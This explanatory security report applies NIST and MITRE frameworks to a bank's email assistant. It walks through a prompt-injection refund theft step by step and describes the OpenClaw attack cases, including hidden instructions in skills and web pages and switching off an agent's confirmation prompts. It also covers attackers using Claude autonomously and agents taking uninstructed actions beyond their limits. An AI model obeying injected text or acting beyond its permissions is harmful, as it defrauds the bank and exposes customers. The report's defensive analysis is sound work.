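In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by the taxonomy's lead author that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It considers statements of the form "no program shorter than *n* can produce this forbidden prompt". Such a statement is true of most forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs shorter than *n*. Suppose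 a checker could prove the statement for one prompt. If *n* is large enough, a program shorter than *n* could search through all possible proofs, find such a proof and print the prompt it concerns. That would contradict the statement, so the checker cannot prove it.

The proof does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will get past any guardrails. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a harmful email without settling it. A filter that blocked every email would stop every attack, but would make the assistant useless. The long record of broken defences is better evidence that the bank's defences will sometimes fail.

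Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is for finding a successful attack to require more resources than attackers have.

### Likelihood and order

Vassilev and colleagues do not estimate how likely each attack is, and they leave aside how organisations should decide what to build or use given these attacks. They write that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they cite, including the Gmail one, involved systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them. The bank's assistant uses a fixed version of its model, so its customers cannot poison the model this way.

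The team can make its own rough ranking of the attacks from the "What the attacker needs" column of the table. Anyone with an email address can try direct prompting, but very few people could tamper with the supplier's model. The ranking doesn't account for motive or how often attempts succeed, so the team will have to add what it knows from past fraud and its own tests.

The taxonomy doesn't cover agents that go wrong without an attacker. According to National Law Review, under the October 2026 practices for AI agent incidents, an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed. The term "control incident" is reserved for significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. The bank needs those practices if the assistant starts paying refunds that no one has asked for.

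NIST's taxonomy also doesn't show how the steps of an attack fit together. A thief might get the assistant to reveal its instructions, use them to write a convincing refund request, and then send it from hundreds of addresses. NIST's index classes the first step as prompt extraction and the second as direct prompting, but doesn't connect them. The third step is ordinary fraud. MITRE's ATLAS is better suited to tracing the whole theft because it groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage.

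## Tracing an attack step by step with MITRE ATLAS

The bank's security team can use MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to trace the refund theft step by step, from the thief's first email to the loss of the money, and look for the best place to interrupt it. The new draft edition of NIST's taxonomy, released on November 9 (NIST, 2026), focuses on attacks on agents but still sorts them into classes.

### How the catalogue works

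The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, or attackers' aims, including Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), Initial Access (getting into the system), Exfiltration (taking data out) and Impact (doing damage). Many of the techniques for achieving these aims have more specific sub-techniques. MITRE also lists mitigations (ways to counter a technique) and case studies, each of which describes a real attack or a researcher's demonstration as a series of techniques.

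Every entry has an identifier. LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection is AML.T0051, its indirect form is AML.T0051.001, and one of the case studies is AML.CS0051. The bank should record the identifiers as well as the names, because MITRE sometimes changes the names. For example, MITRE called AI Agent Tool Invocation "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025.

An entry also shows which kinds of AI system it applies to. MITRE lists Evade AI Model only for predictive AI, so the team can set it aside, although whoever looks after the bank's fraud detector will need it.

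Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity grade based on the strength of the evidence for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in academic research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. Tampering with AI hardware before it reaches the buyer is graded only "feasible", while supplying a poisoned tool to an AI agent is graded "realized" because attackers have already stolen users' private data that way.

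ATLAS grades Manipulate AI Model as "realized", along with its sub-technique of hiding ordinary malware in a model file, but it grades the sub-technique of poisoning the model's weights as only "demonstrated". A team that looked up only the main technique would overestimate the evidence for poisoning. A single real incident is enough for "realized", the highest grade, so a technique with that grade isn't necessarily common.

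### When to use ATT&CK as well

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATT&CK is "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026), while ATLAS also includes attacks that have worked only in research. In October 2021 ATLAS had 30 techniques and 16 tactics, 14 of them taken from ATT&CK (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021).

In the July 2026 file, 14 of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. One of the other two, AI Model Access, covers the ways of reaching a model, from using a product built on it to knowing everything about its internals. The other, AI Attack Staging, covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise attacks on.

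ATT&CK is much larger. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the section on company networks in version 20, dated October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. ATT&CK now includes some attacks on AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) as new techniques. Other entries, such as Query Public AI Services (T1682), cover attackers' use of AI as a tool. MITRE also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to its records of real campaigns.

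The bank needs both catalogues because one attack can cross from ordinary software into the AI system. Suppose a criminal steals an employee's password, logs in to the network and puts a false fee schedule in the document store. ATT&CK covers the stolen password and the movement through the network. ATLAS better covers what happens when the assistant reads the schedule. It has separate entries for how an attacker finds out which tools an agent has, which documents it can reach and which events activate it.

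Prompt injection now has different ID numbers in the two catalogues. The bank should use one set in its incident records, or it may count the same kind of attack under two headings.

### How a technique enters the catalogue

Anyone can propose a new technique, mitigation or case study for ATLAS, based on a real incident or a piece of research. MITRE's staff review the submission and fit it into the existing structure, and it appears in a later release.

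The first techniques specifically about agents came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already published the AI Agents Attack Matrix, a list of attacks based on its own and other people's research. MITRE and Zenity adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from the list for the September 2025 release. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory so that they affect later conversations. In another, the attacker makes an agent leak data through something it is allowed to do, such as sending an email.

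Larger companies contribute through the Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for their part in the phase that ended in April 2026. The 16 include Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and five banks, among them JPMorganChase and Citigroup. The project helped develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also produced a simpler way to submit entries, a filter for maturity grades and early tools for imitating attacks, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

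The project also supported a knowledge graph, which stores the catalogue as a network of linked entries. A user could start from one mitigation and follow the links to every technique it counters, without opening entries one by one. MITRE (2026) has since published an AI agent that uses the graph to answer questions about ATLAS.

The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The security company Vectra AI, in *MITRE ATLAS explained*, reports 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 release. The added tactic was Lateral Movement, moving from one system to others nearby. An index of the data file that MITRE (2026) published in May 2026 lists 101 techniques. ATLAS gained 35 techniques in the eight months from September 2025, about as many as in the previous four years (36). Much of this growth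 came from techniques involving agents, so a bank that checked its assistant against ATLAS in the summer of 2025 should check it again.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE can also add entries quickly when a new product causes trouble. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that acts across its user's computer systems without continuous human oversight. On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases, the latest of them only six days old:

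- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, read the stored passwords for connected services and gave an agent commands (AML.CS0048).
- Researchers published a "skill", an add-on for the agent, with a malicious prompt hidden inside. They also exploited weaknesses in the site that hosted it to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour (AML.CS0049).
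- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could hand over the user's whole computer. The attacker could change the agent's settings so that it stopped asking the user for confirmation (AML.CS0050).
- Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a script, which added lasting instructions to its future prompts and let the attacker send it new commands (AML.CS0051).

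MITRE broke each case into techniques and drew them as a graph to see where the attack paths met. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the shared points "chokepoint techniques". Prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to the agent's configuration were among the most common. The team also identified seven new techniques.

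Four cases are little evidence of which techniques are most likely, particularly since researchers carried out all four attacks. They show what is possible, but criminals may prefer simpler methods. The investigation also covered attacks better than defences. MITRE listed the mitigations for three techniques as "still under investigation", including changing an agent's configuration, a technique that had been in ATLAS since September 2025.

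### The refund theft as an attack path

In ATLAS, the refund theft from the previous section has six steps.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | The thief emails customer service a harmless question and can tell from the reply that an AI system answers the mail |
| 2 | Discovery | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) | Further questions lead the assistant to reveal its instructions, including the refund tool and the $200 limit |
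| 3 | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | The thief sends a refund request that contains instructions for the model |
| 4 | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | The email activates the assistant, and the model follows the thief's instructions |
| 5 (main safeguard here) | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | The assistant calls the refund tool |
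| 6 | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | The bank pays |

The thief then opens more email accounts (Establish Accounts, AML.T0021) and repeats the attack from step 3. Real attackers often return to an earlier stage or skip one, so the team shouldn't expect every theft to follow the table's order.

Some of these steps have precedents. MITRE grades Active Scanning as "realized", and its entry mentions emailing an organisation's service addresses to find out whether an AI agent manages the inbox. PromptRiskDB, a copy of ATLAS data, lists step 3 as "demonstrated". The entry cites a June 2025 exercise in which researchers from Cato Networks, a security company, attacked AI systems through Jira Service Management, a product for handling support requests that, like the bank's mailbox, takes in text from outsiders.

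In step 4, the bank records a customer's hostile email as "direct prompting" under NIST's taxonomy. MITRE's *Triggered* describes an injection set off by an action or event in the victim's environment, and says such injections often target agents. The email's arrival is such an event. The team can record both labels because NIST's depends on who sent the text, while MITRE's depends on what caused the model to start processing it.

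The bank can do little about the first three steps, because it has to accept emails from strangers and answer them. It can hide the assistant's instructions better, but a patient thief could still guess that a bank's assistant handles refunds. At step 4, the bank depends on the model and its filters, which will sometimes fail. It has more control at step 5, because the refund tool is ordinary software that a persuasive email cannot influence.

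The matching mitigation is Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE listed it against five techniques, including prompt injection and the theft of data through an agent's tools. It listed Generative AI Guardrails, which check what goes into and comes out of a model, against six. These counts show how many techniques a mitigation might help against, but they don't measure how well it works. Guardrails are the weaker choice here because they have to recognise each attack.

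If the bank applied the restriction literally, it would have to end automatic refunds, because every customer's email is untrusted. It could instead program the refund tool to pay back only a fee that its own records show the customer paid, only once, and only to the account that paid it. An employee would decide on any other refund. A thief might still persuade the assistant to return a genuine fee, but could never get more than they had paid.

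The same check limits the losses from a forwarded message with hidden instructions, a false fee schedule or a model with a backdoor, because all three attacks can take money only through the refund tool. It does not stop the assistant from emailing one customer's details to another (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086). The email tool needs its own rule, such as allowing account details only in messages to the address on file for that account.

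### What Anthropic found when it mapped real attackers

An attack path like the bank's is a guess about what criminals might do, but the AI company Anthropic has used ATT&CK to classify what some actually did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

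The 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time. That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so the total probably counts each technique once per account rather than counting every command.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. While 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement inside a network. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The average was 46.8 overall and 56.4 for accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, because someone already moving through a victim's network is likely to score higher for damage.

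The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself, from finding targets to taking data. Beckwith (2026) argues in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* that defenders therefore need to detect behaviour and look beyond the traditional signs of an attack.

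The figures cover only one company's customers, and only those it caught and knew enough about to classify. Attackers who used another company's model or did the later stages by hand would be missing or look less active than they were. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

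Comparing these results with later data will also take extra work. In this study, 84.4% of the attackers used techniques from the Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

The study's main limit for the bank is that it covers people who attack with AI, mostly against ordinary computers. It does not estimate how many of them would send a hostile email to a customer service assistant.

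### Criticisms of the catalogues

ATLAS has over a hundred techniques but no figures for how often attackers use each one, which is its most serious weakness for a team with a limited budget. MITRE suggests using maturity as a stand-in for likelihood. This helps to separate laboratory results from attacks that criminals have carried out, but it can't rank two techniques that are both rated "realized". Frequency figures would have to come from organisations reporting their own incidents, and MITRE runs a separate service for sharing these. Until that service has enough reports, the bank's own fraud records are probably a better guide to what its attackers want.

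Another criticism is that MITRE depends on companies with something to sell. Of the 15 new techniques and sub-techniques in the September 2025 release, 14 came through Zenity, whose business grows if customers worry about agents. Zenity did not invent the danger, though, since by February 2026 MITRE had graded one of the 14, the theft of data through an agent's tools, as realized. The banks in the Secure AI project have a different interest, because they have to defend such systems. Bias is more likely in what the catalogue leaves out, because attacks that no contributor studies or sells protection against may take longer to be added.

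ATT&CK doesn't fully cover agents either. Guru and colleagues could match every observation to it, but found no identifiers for the behaviours that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as using an AI system to choose targets or run a whole attack without human help. They want MITRE to add categories for these behaviours, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) defends the present approach. The security company points out that ATT&CK describes behaviour, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. This is convincing for the choice of safeguards, because a stolen password gives the same access whoever uses it. It is less convincing for detection and response, because a bank that needs an hour to notice an intrusion may be too late if an AI agent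 finishes the attack in ten minutes.

Defences are covered even less thoroughly. MITRE's D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" they affect, such as files or network traffic. MITRE's page on indirect prompt injection, *Indirect*, lists no artifacts yet, so a team that starts from this attack finds no defences there.

Teams can also misuse either catalogue as a checklist. They colour in the techniques for which they have some safeguard, and the resulting chart looks reassuring. The bank could install a mail filter and mark prompt injection as covered, even if the filter only catches phrases from last year's attacks. Rees warns students that ATT&CK is "a vocabulary, not a checklist". The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) sees ATLAS as part of the solution, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks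 or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

MITRE researchers examined 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows computers and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show how deep or good the detection is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a method that also measures how many ways of carrying out a technique a defender can detect, and how well. They also describe Attack Flow, a tool for drawing an attack as connected steps.

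The bank can do something similar by adding a column to its six-step table for each step's safeguard and the result of that safeguard's last test. If the entry for step 4 reads "mail filter, stopped 46 of 50 test emails", the directors can see why step 5 needs its own safeguard.

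## Choosing safeguards

The bank's attack path pointed to the refund tool as the best place to stop a theft. The security team now has to turn this into safeguards that an auditor can check, and find out whether it has neglected other parts of the system. Using NIST's documents, the team can pick an outcome from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), check the Cyber AI Profile for what AI changes about that outcome, then choose a control from SP 800-53 and adapt it to the assistant.

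### Outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework

CSF 2.0 has 106 subcategories, each describing one outcome, grouped into 22 categories under the six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and who makes decisions. Identify covers the organisation's assets and the risks to them. Protect covers most of the safeguards, and Detect covers finding attacks that get past them. Respond covers dealing with an incident, and Recover covers restoring normal work.

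The bank's assistant needs safeguards from all six functions. Govern covers the rule about who may raise the refund limit, and Identify covers the assistant's inventory entry. Protect covers limits on the payment account, and Detect covers an alert when refunds suddenly rise. Respond covers switching the assistant off during an attack, and Recover covers the checks before switching it on again.

Each subcategory has a code. In PR.AA-05, PR stands for Protect, AA for the category on identity management, authentication and access control, and 05 for one outcome within it. To achieve that outcome, an organisation sets out permissions in a policy, then manages, enforces and reviews them. It also applies least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means no single person or account can carry out a sensitive task alone.

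A team normally records which outcomes it achieves today and which it wants to achieve, then works on the difference. The CSF leaves the method open, so one bank could achieve PR.AA-05 with an expensive access management product, while another could use a spreadsheet and a careful engineer for a small system. An auditor therefore needs something more specific than the outcome to test.

### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

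Megas and colleagues go through the 106 subcategories and note what AI changes about them, from three angles that they call focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. The bank's assistant belongs here.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, such as picking out the real threats from a large volume of alerts, and about the risks of relying on it.
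- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI themselves, for example to write convincing fake emails to staff.

The profile leaves "AI" undefined to stay useful as the technology changes. Its examples range from large language models to search engines and expert systems.

The profile has six tables, one for each CSF function. The first column gives the CSF outcome. The second, "general considerations", lists points that apply to more than one focus area, along with the matching SP 800-53 controls. The other three columns cover the focus areas Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each of these columns gives a proposed priority, sample considerations and references to other guidance, and the Defend column also suggests ways to use AI to achieve the outcome.

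Outcomes with a priority of 1 are high priority, and organisations should usually address them first. Priority 2 is moderate, and priority 3 is "foundational", meaning generally important but less urgent. The numbers don't measure how hard an outcome is to achieve. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it.

The table below summarises three entries, leaving out their references.

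| Part of the entry | PR.AA-05: permissions | GV.OC-05: what the organisation depends on | ID.IM-04: incident response and other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| General considerations | Give AI systems their own permissions and policies, separate from those of other users and devices. Give AI agents only the permissions their role requires. | AI output is unpredictable. Explain the system's abilities and limits to users, and set up guardrails and backup plans. | None |
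| Secure | Priority 1. AI systems can interact in unpredictable ways, so they may need new policies on permissions. | Priority 1. Identify the business results that rely on AI and tell the teams concerned. Users need to know how to spot a mistake and what to do about it. | Priority 3. Have procedures for reducing what a model can reach, finding the problem in the logs and restoring a stable version. |
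| Defend | Priority 2. AI can flag unusual logins. Review the privileges of defensive agents regularly. | Priority 2. Identify the defences that rely on AI. Have people check its output, and set a confidence level for acting on it. | Priority 3. Plan how to disable a model's autonomy, study its logs and restore a validated version. |
| Thwart | Priority 1. Standard practices apply, but access policies must withstand attackers who use AI to steal passwords and keys. | Priority 3. Standard practices apply. | Priority 2. Standard practices apply, but plans need to keep up with changes in AI-enabled attacks. |

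Entries like these are better for spotting omissions than for designing safeguards. The bank learns from PR.AA-05 that the assistant should have its own permissions and must not log in as an employee, but the entry does not specify which permissions to grant. ID.IM-04 has the most practical advice of the three and the lowest rating under Secure. The bank would be right to raise that rating to 1, because a system that can pay out money at night urgently needs a plan for cutting off its tools.

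Readers can also miss advice by looking only at the column that seems to concern them. PR.AA-02 covers verifying identities and tying them to credentials, and its Secure column says only "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The general considerations next to it include a warning that an agent may have access to data and tools that its user lacks, and a recommendation to use cryptographic signing to tie the agent's identity to its credentials. An engineer at the bank who filtered the table for "Secure" would miss both the warning and the recommendation.

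The references are another obstacle for a small team. Under Secure, the entry for PR.AA-05 cites 23 numbered items from a security framework by the data company Databricks, four ATLAS mitigations and several other sources, with no indication of which to read first.

### What users asked NIST to change

NIST held public workshops on its Cyber AI Profile in April 2025 and January 2026. Before the first, commenters urged NIST to "not reinvent the wheel" (Friedman, 2025, *NIST launches work to develop artificial intelligence profile of cybersecurity framework*). The themes of that workshop included fitting AI into existing frameworks, supply-chain security, and identity and access control (NIST, *Cyber AI Profile Presentation*). The official summary, IR 8578, came out 16 months after the workshop (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop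 #1*).

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (IR 8607; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists stability over time, consistent terminology and usability among the main themes of the second workshop. Participants told NIST that the profile was on track to give different industries a shared vocabulary for AI, but the draft's glossary was still empty. NIST has since had to replace "AI" with "SI" in new documents, which will not help a bank and its suppliers to use the same terms.

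Participants' requests for stability and usability were harder to reconcile. They asked NIST to avoid overly specific guidelines, which would soon be out of date, but they also wanted use cases, worked examples and resources for putting the guidance into practice. NIST could satisfy both by keeping the profile general and putting the details in the control overlays, once those exist. Participants also suggested a workbook that readers can filter, a machine-readable version and more hyperlinks. In May 2026, NIST held a working session on formats and the needs of different roles.

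The draft and the workshop drew more than 1,400 comments. Many commenters found the priorities unclear, and NIST now prefers to remove them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April 28 working session also lists three alternatives: defining the present levels better, adding a fourth level for prerequisites, or showing how far AI changes each outcome instead of how urgent it is. NIST's slides for that session, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), illustrate the last alternative with a mock-up of PR.AA-01, which covers managing identities and credentials. In the mock-up's Thwart column, the label "Substantial" appears directly above a statement that standard practices apply. The label may be only a placeholder, but it would confuse readers of the final profile.

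NIST argues that priorities differ between sectors, go out of date and may conflict with those in another profile that the same organisation uses. A low ranking could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something it considers critical, as might happen with ID.IM-04 at the bank. These are good reasons to distrust a universal ranking. But without one, each organisation has to set its own priorities, and a regional bank has fewer people to do this than a large one. A ranking made for the financial sector would suit it better than a universal ranking or none at all.

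NIST also proposes to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". Commenters had complained that the old phrase was ambiguous and that standard controls are not enough for some risks of language models, such as hostile prompts and the theft of weights. The new phrase is a weaker claim, but NIST's preferred definition of it still describes an organisation's existing security activities as sufficient for AI systems. Another definition that NIST considered would still require organisations to make sure that safeguards cover an AI system's components, connections and "action channels". That definition would have been more useful to the bank, whose refund tool is an action channel.

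Many commenters wanted more on AI agents. NIST prefers to add material only where agents make the most difference, rather than write a separate section or discuss them under every subcategory. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May 5 session suggests topics under each function, including transaction limits, access that expires, logs of every tool call and a quick way to disable an agent's account. The proposed text for PR.AA-01 adds a mention of "tightly scoped access rights" to data, models and tools.

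By December 2026, NIST had not published a draft containing any of this. Its roadmap lists a third workshop and possibly a second public draft between the initial public draft and the final version. The bank should therefore treat the priorities as one opinion, and not build its internal reports around numbering that NIST intends to drop.

### Controls, baselines and overlays

SP 800-53 divides its controls into 20 families, such as Access Control (AC) and System and Information Integrity (SI). Each control has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. RA-5, for example, requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them decide how often. Many controls also have enhancements, which add to the basic requirement. SC-7 requires organisations to protect a system's boundaries, and its tenth enhancement, SC-7(10), requires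 them to prevent anyone from taking data out.

Few systems need the whole catalogue, so NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. According to NIST, an overlay can add or remove controls, change their wording, fill in their blanks and provide extra guidance.

NIST plans to publish four volumes covering the five use cases in COSAiS, its overlay project for AI, and a fifth report explaining the method.

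| Planned report | Subject | Available by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline with 11 sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI, such as assistants built on language models | Description of the use case |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Description of the use case |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents (two use cases) | Descriptions of the use cases |

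The bank's assistant needs volumes B and D, which have no controls yet. In January, NIST (2026) planned to issue drafts of the overview and volume A by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30. NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, but it still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and volume D is last in the planned order. For volume D, NIST will use responses from more than 500 organisations and individuals to its request for information on agent security, according to the slides for its May 5 session, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

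The January outline covers two uses of predictive AI: forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. The second resembles the bank's problem in that anyone can send in a résumé. To choose controls, NIST matches the attacks in the AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, notes which of these the organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the two tasks.

An overlay entry begins with the control's number and name, and shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline. It also lists when the control applies in the model's life (during training, deployment or maintenance, or continuously), any assumptions, the changes to the control for AI, and the attacks the control addresses.

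The changes so far are modest. NIST added to the discussion of all 11 sample controls but changed none of the requirements. Only for RA-5 did it fill in a value that the control leaves organisations to set, recommending vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. Six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would still give many organisations new work.

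The outline lists another 48 controls that NIST may include. One, SI-10(5), restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. This could suit a factory that feeds its own sensor readings into a model, but the bank would have to close its customer service mailbox to comply. A team that borrows controls from the predictive overlay while waiting for the agent overlay therefore has to check each one against what its system does.

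NIST also assumes that users of the overlays have already put the moderate baseline in place. Federal agencies are used to these baselines, but a regional bank may have organised its security around other standards. It would first have to find out which baseline controls it already has under another name. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption in light of feedback.

### The assistant's permissions, from outcome to evidence

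The bank can already trace one outcome, PR.AA-05, through to specific controls. The Cyber AI Profile rates this outcome as high priority for securing AI systems and recommends giving an agent only the permissions its role requires. The profile lists 12 matching controls from SP 800-53, including AC-3 (enforcing permissions), AC-5 (separation of duties) and AC-6 (least privilege), so the bank needs more than AC-6 to achieve the whole outcome.

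The predictive outline applies AC-6 (least privilege) to AI agents and other software as well as people. It suggests giving each service that trains, runs or monitors a model its own identity, and limiting accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

These suggestions mainly protect the model from people who should not have access to it. The bank has the opposite problem, because it has to protect its payment system from the model. The attack numbers in the outline's AC-6 entry (NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013) also differ from those for prompt injection. The team therefore has to write its own version until the agent overlay appears. It might read as follows:

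> **Illustrative wording for AC-6 (not NIST text).** The assistant has its own account on each system it uses and shares none of them with staff. Its document store account is read-only. Its payment account can only refund fees that the bank's records show the customer paid. It can refund each fee only once, to the account that paid it, up to $200 per refund and $2,000 per day. The payment system enforces these limits regardless of the model's output. The operational risk manager reviews the permissions every quarter, and whenever the bank adds a tool or changes the model.

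The daily cap on refunds limits losses if the check on fees fails. The attacker who took $1 million in the earlier calculation could then take at most $2,000 a day, or $14,000 if nobody noticed for a week. But ten refunds of $200 would use up the cap, and honest customers would then have to wait for an employee, so the bank should set it a little above its normal daily refund total.

An auditor might file the dollar limits under AC-3 instead, because they restrict how the assistant uses a permission it needs. The choice of label doesn't affect security as long as the bank's records show where the limits are and who maintains them.

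SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide for assessing controls, describes three methods: examining records, interviewing people and testing. An assessor could use all three for the illustrative wording.

| Method | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Lists of the assistant's permissions, exported from the payment, email and document systems; the latest quarterly review | Nobody can explain why the assistant has a certain permission, or the bank added a tool without a review |
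| Interview | The payment engineer's account of where each limit operates | The $200 limit exists only in the assistant's instructions |
| Test | Requests sent directly to a test copy of the payment system from the assistant's account: a refund of $201, the same refund twice, a refund to a different account, and one that takes the day's total above $2,000 | The payment system accepts any of the four |

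The tester bypasses the model because an assistant that declined an emailed request for $201 might accept the same request another time. A payment system that rejects the request will reject it every time unless someone changes the software.

### Do familiar controls fit AI agents?

NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, and their assessors know how to check its controls. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that advances in AI do not necessarily require fundamental changes to how organisations handle cybersecurity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Profile for NIST CSF Would Help Risk Management Pros*. Companies with established security programmes save money if this is true, but the bank's case supports the claim. The bank's most dependable protection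 is a permission check of a kind banks used long before language models existed.

However, least privilege can't stop an account from taking a permitted action for the wrong reason. Suppose a customer uses prompt injection to get back a $35 overdraft fee that the bank was entitled to charge. The payment system would approve the refund because it is under the limit, goes to the right account and matches a fee that the records show the customer paid. The bank would pass all four tests in the table and still lose $35. To prevent this, it would need a rule about which fees qualify for a refund, or an employee to decide.

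Companies have told NIST about a similar gap. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both think existing federal definitions of a security incident poorly fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A filing from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, more than today's agents offer. If the bank's assistant handled 20,000 emails a month, it would make 20 mistakes a month at 99.9% reliability and one every five months at 99.999%. Access controls would limit the damage from each mistake but would not reduce the number of mistakes.

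The most common requests in these filings included an overlay or profile for agents, a separate layer of predictable software to enforce policy, and identities for agents with narrowly limited credentials. The last two are familiar controls applied to agents. Most of the criticism is therefore compatible with NIST's approach. The filers mainly object that NIST has not yet explained how to apply the controls to agents.

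The criticism that the guidance arrives late is harder to answer. Members of the Cybersecurity Coalition have warned that frameworks that are rarely updated will struggle to keep pace with agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. NIST published its concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and may not finish the agent volume until 2027, but the bank's assistant is already answering customers.

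NIST's delay in publishing the agent overlay does little harm to the bank's work on permissions, because AC-6 is final and the team can adapt it in an afternoon. The delay matters more for questions on which the bank has less experience, such as when an employee should approve an agent's action. It also makes organisations harder to compare, because every bank has to write its own version of AC-6 until NIST publishes the overlay, and a supplier or auditor who deals with ten banks may have to read ten versions.

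## Building and deploying AI systems

The bank's wording for AC-6 sets out what the assistant may do once it is running. Weaknesses can enter earlier, when a supplier trains the model or when the bank's engineers connect it to the refund tool, and new ones can appear in daily use. CISA covers all these stages in guidance published jointly with cybersecurity agencies in allied countries and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also helps protect the US government's most sensitive computer systems.

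### The guidelines of 2023 and 2024

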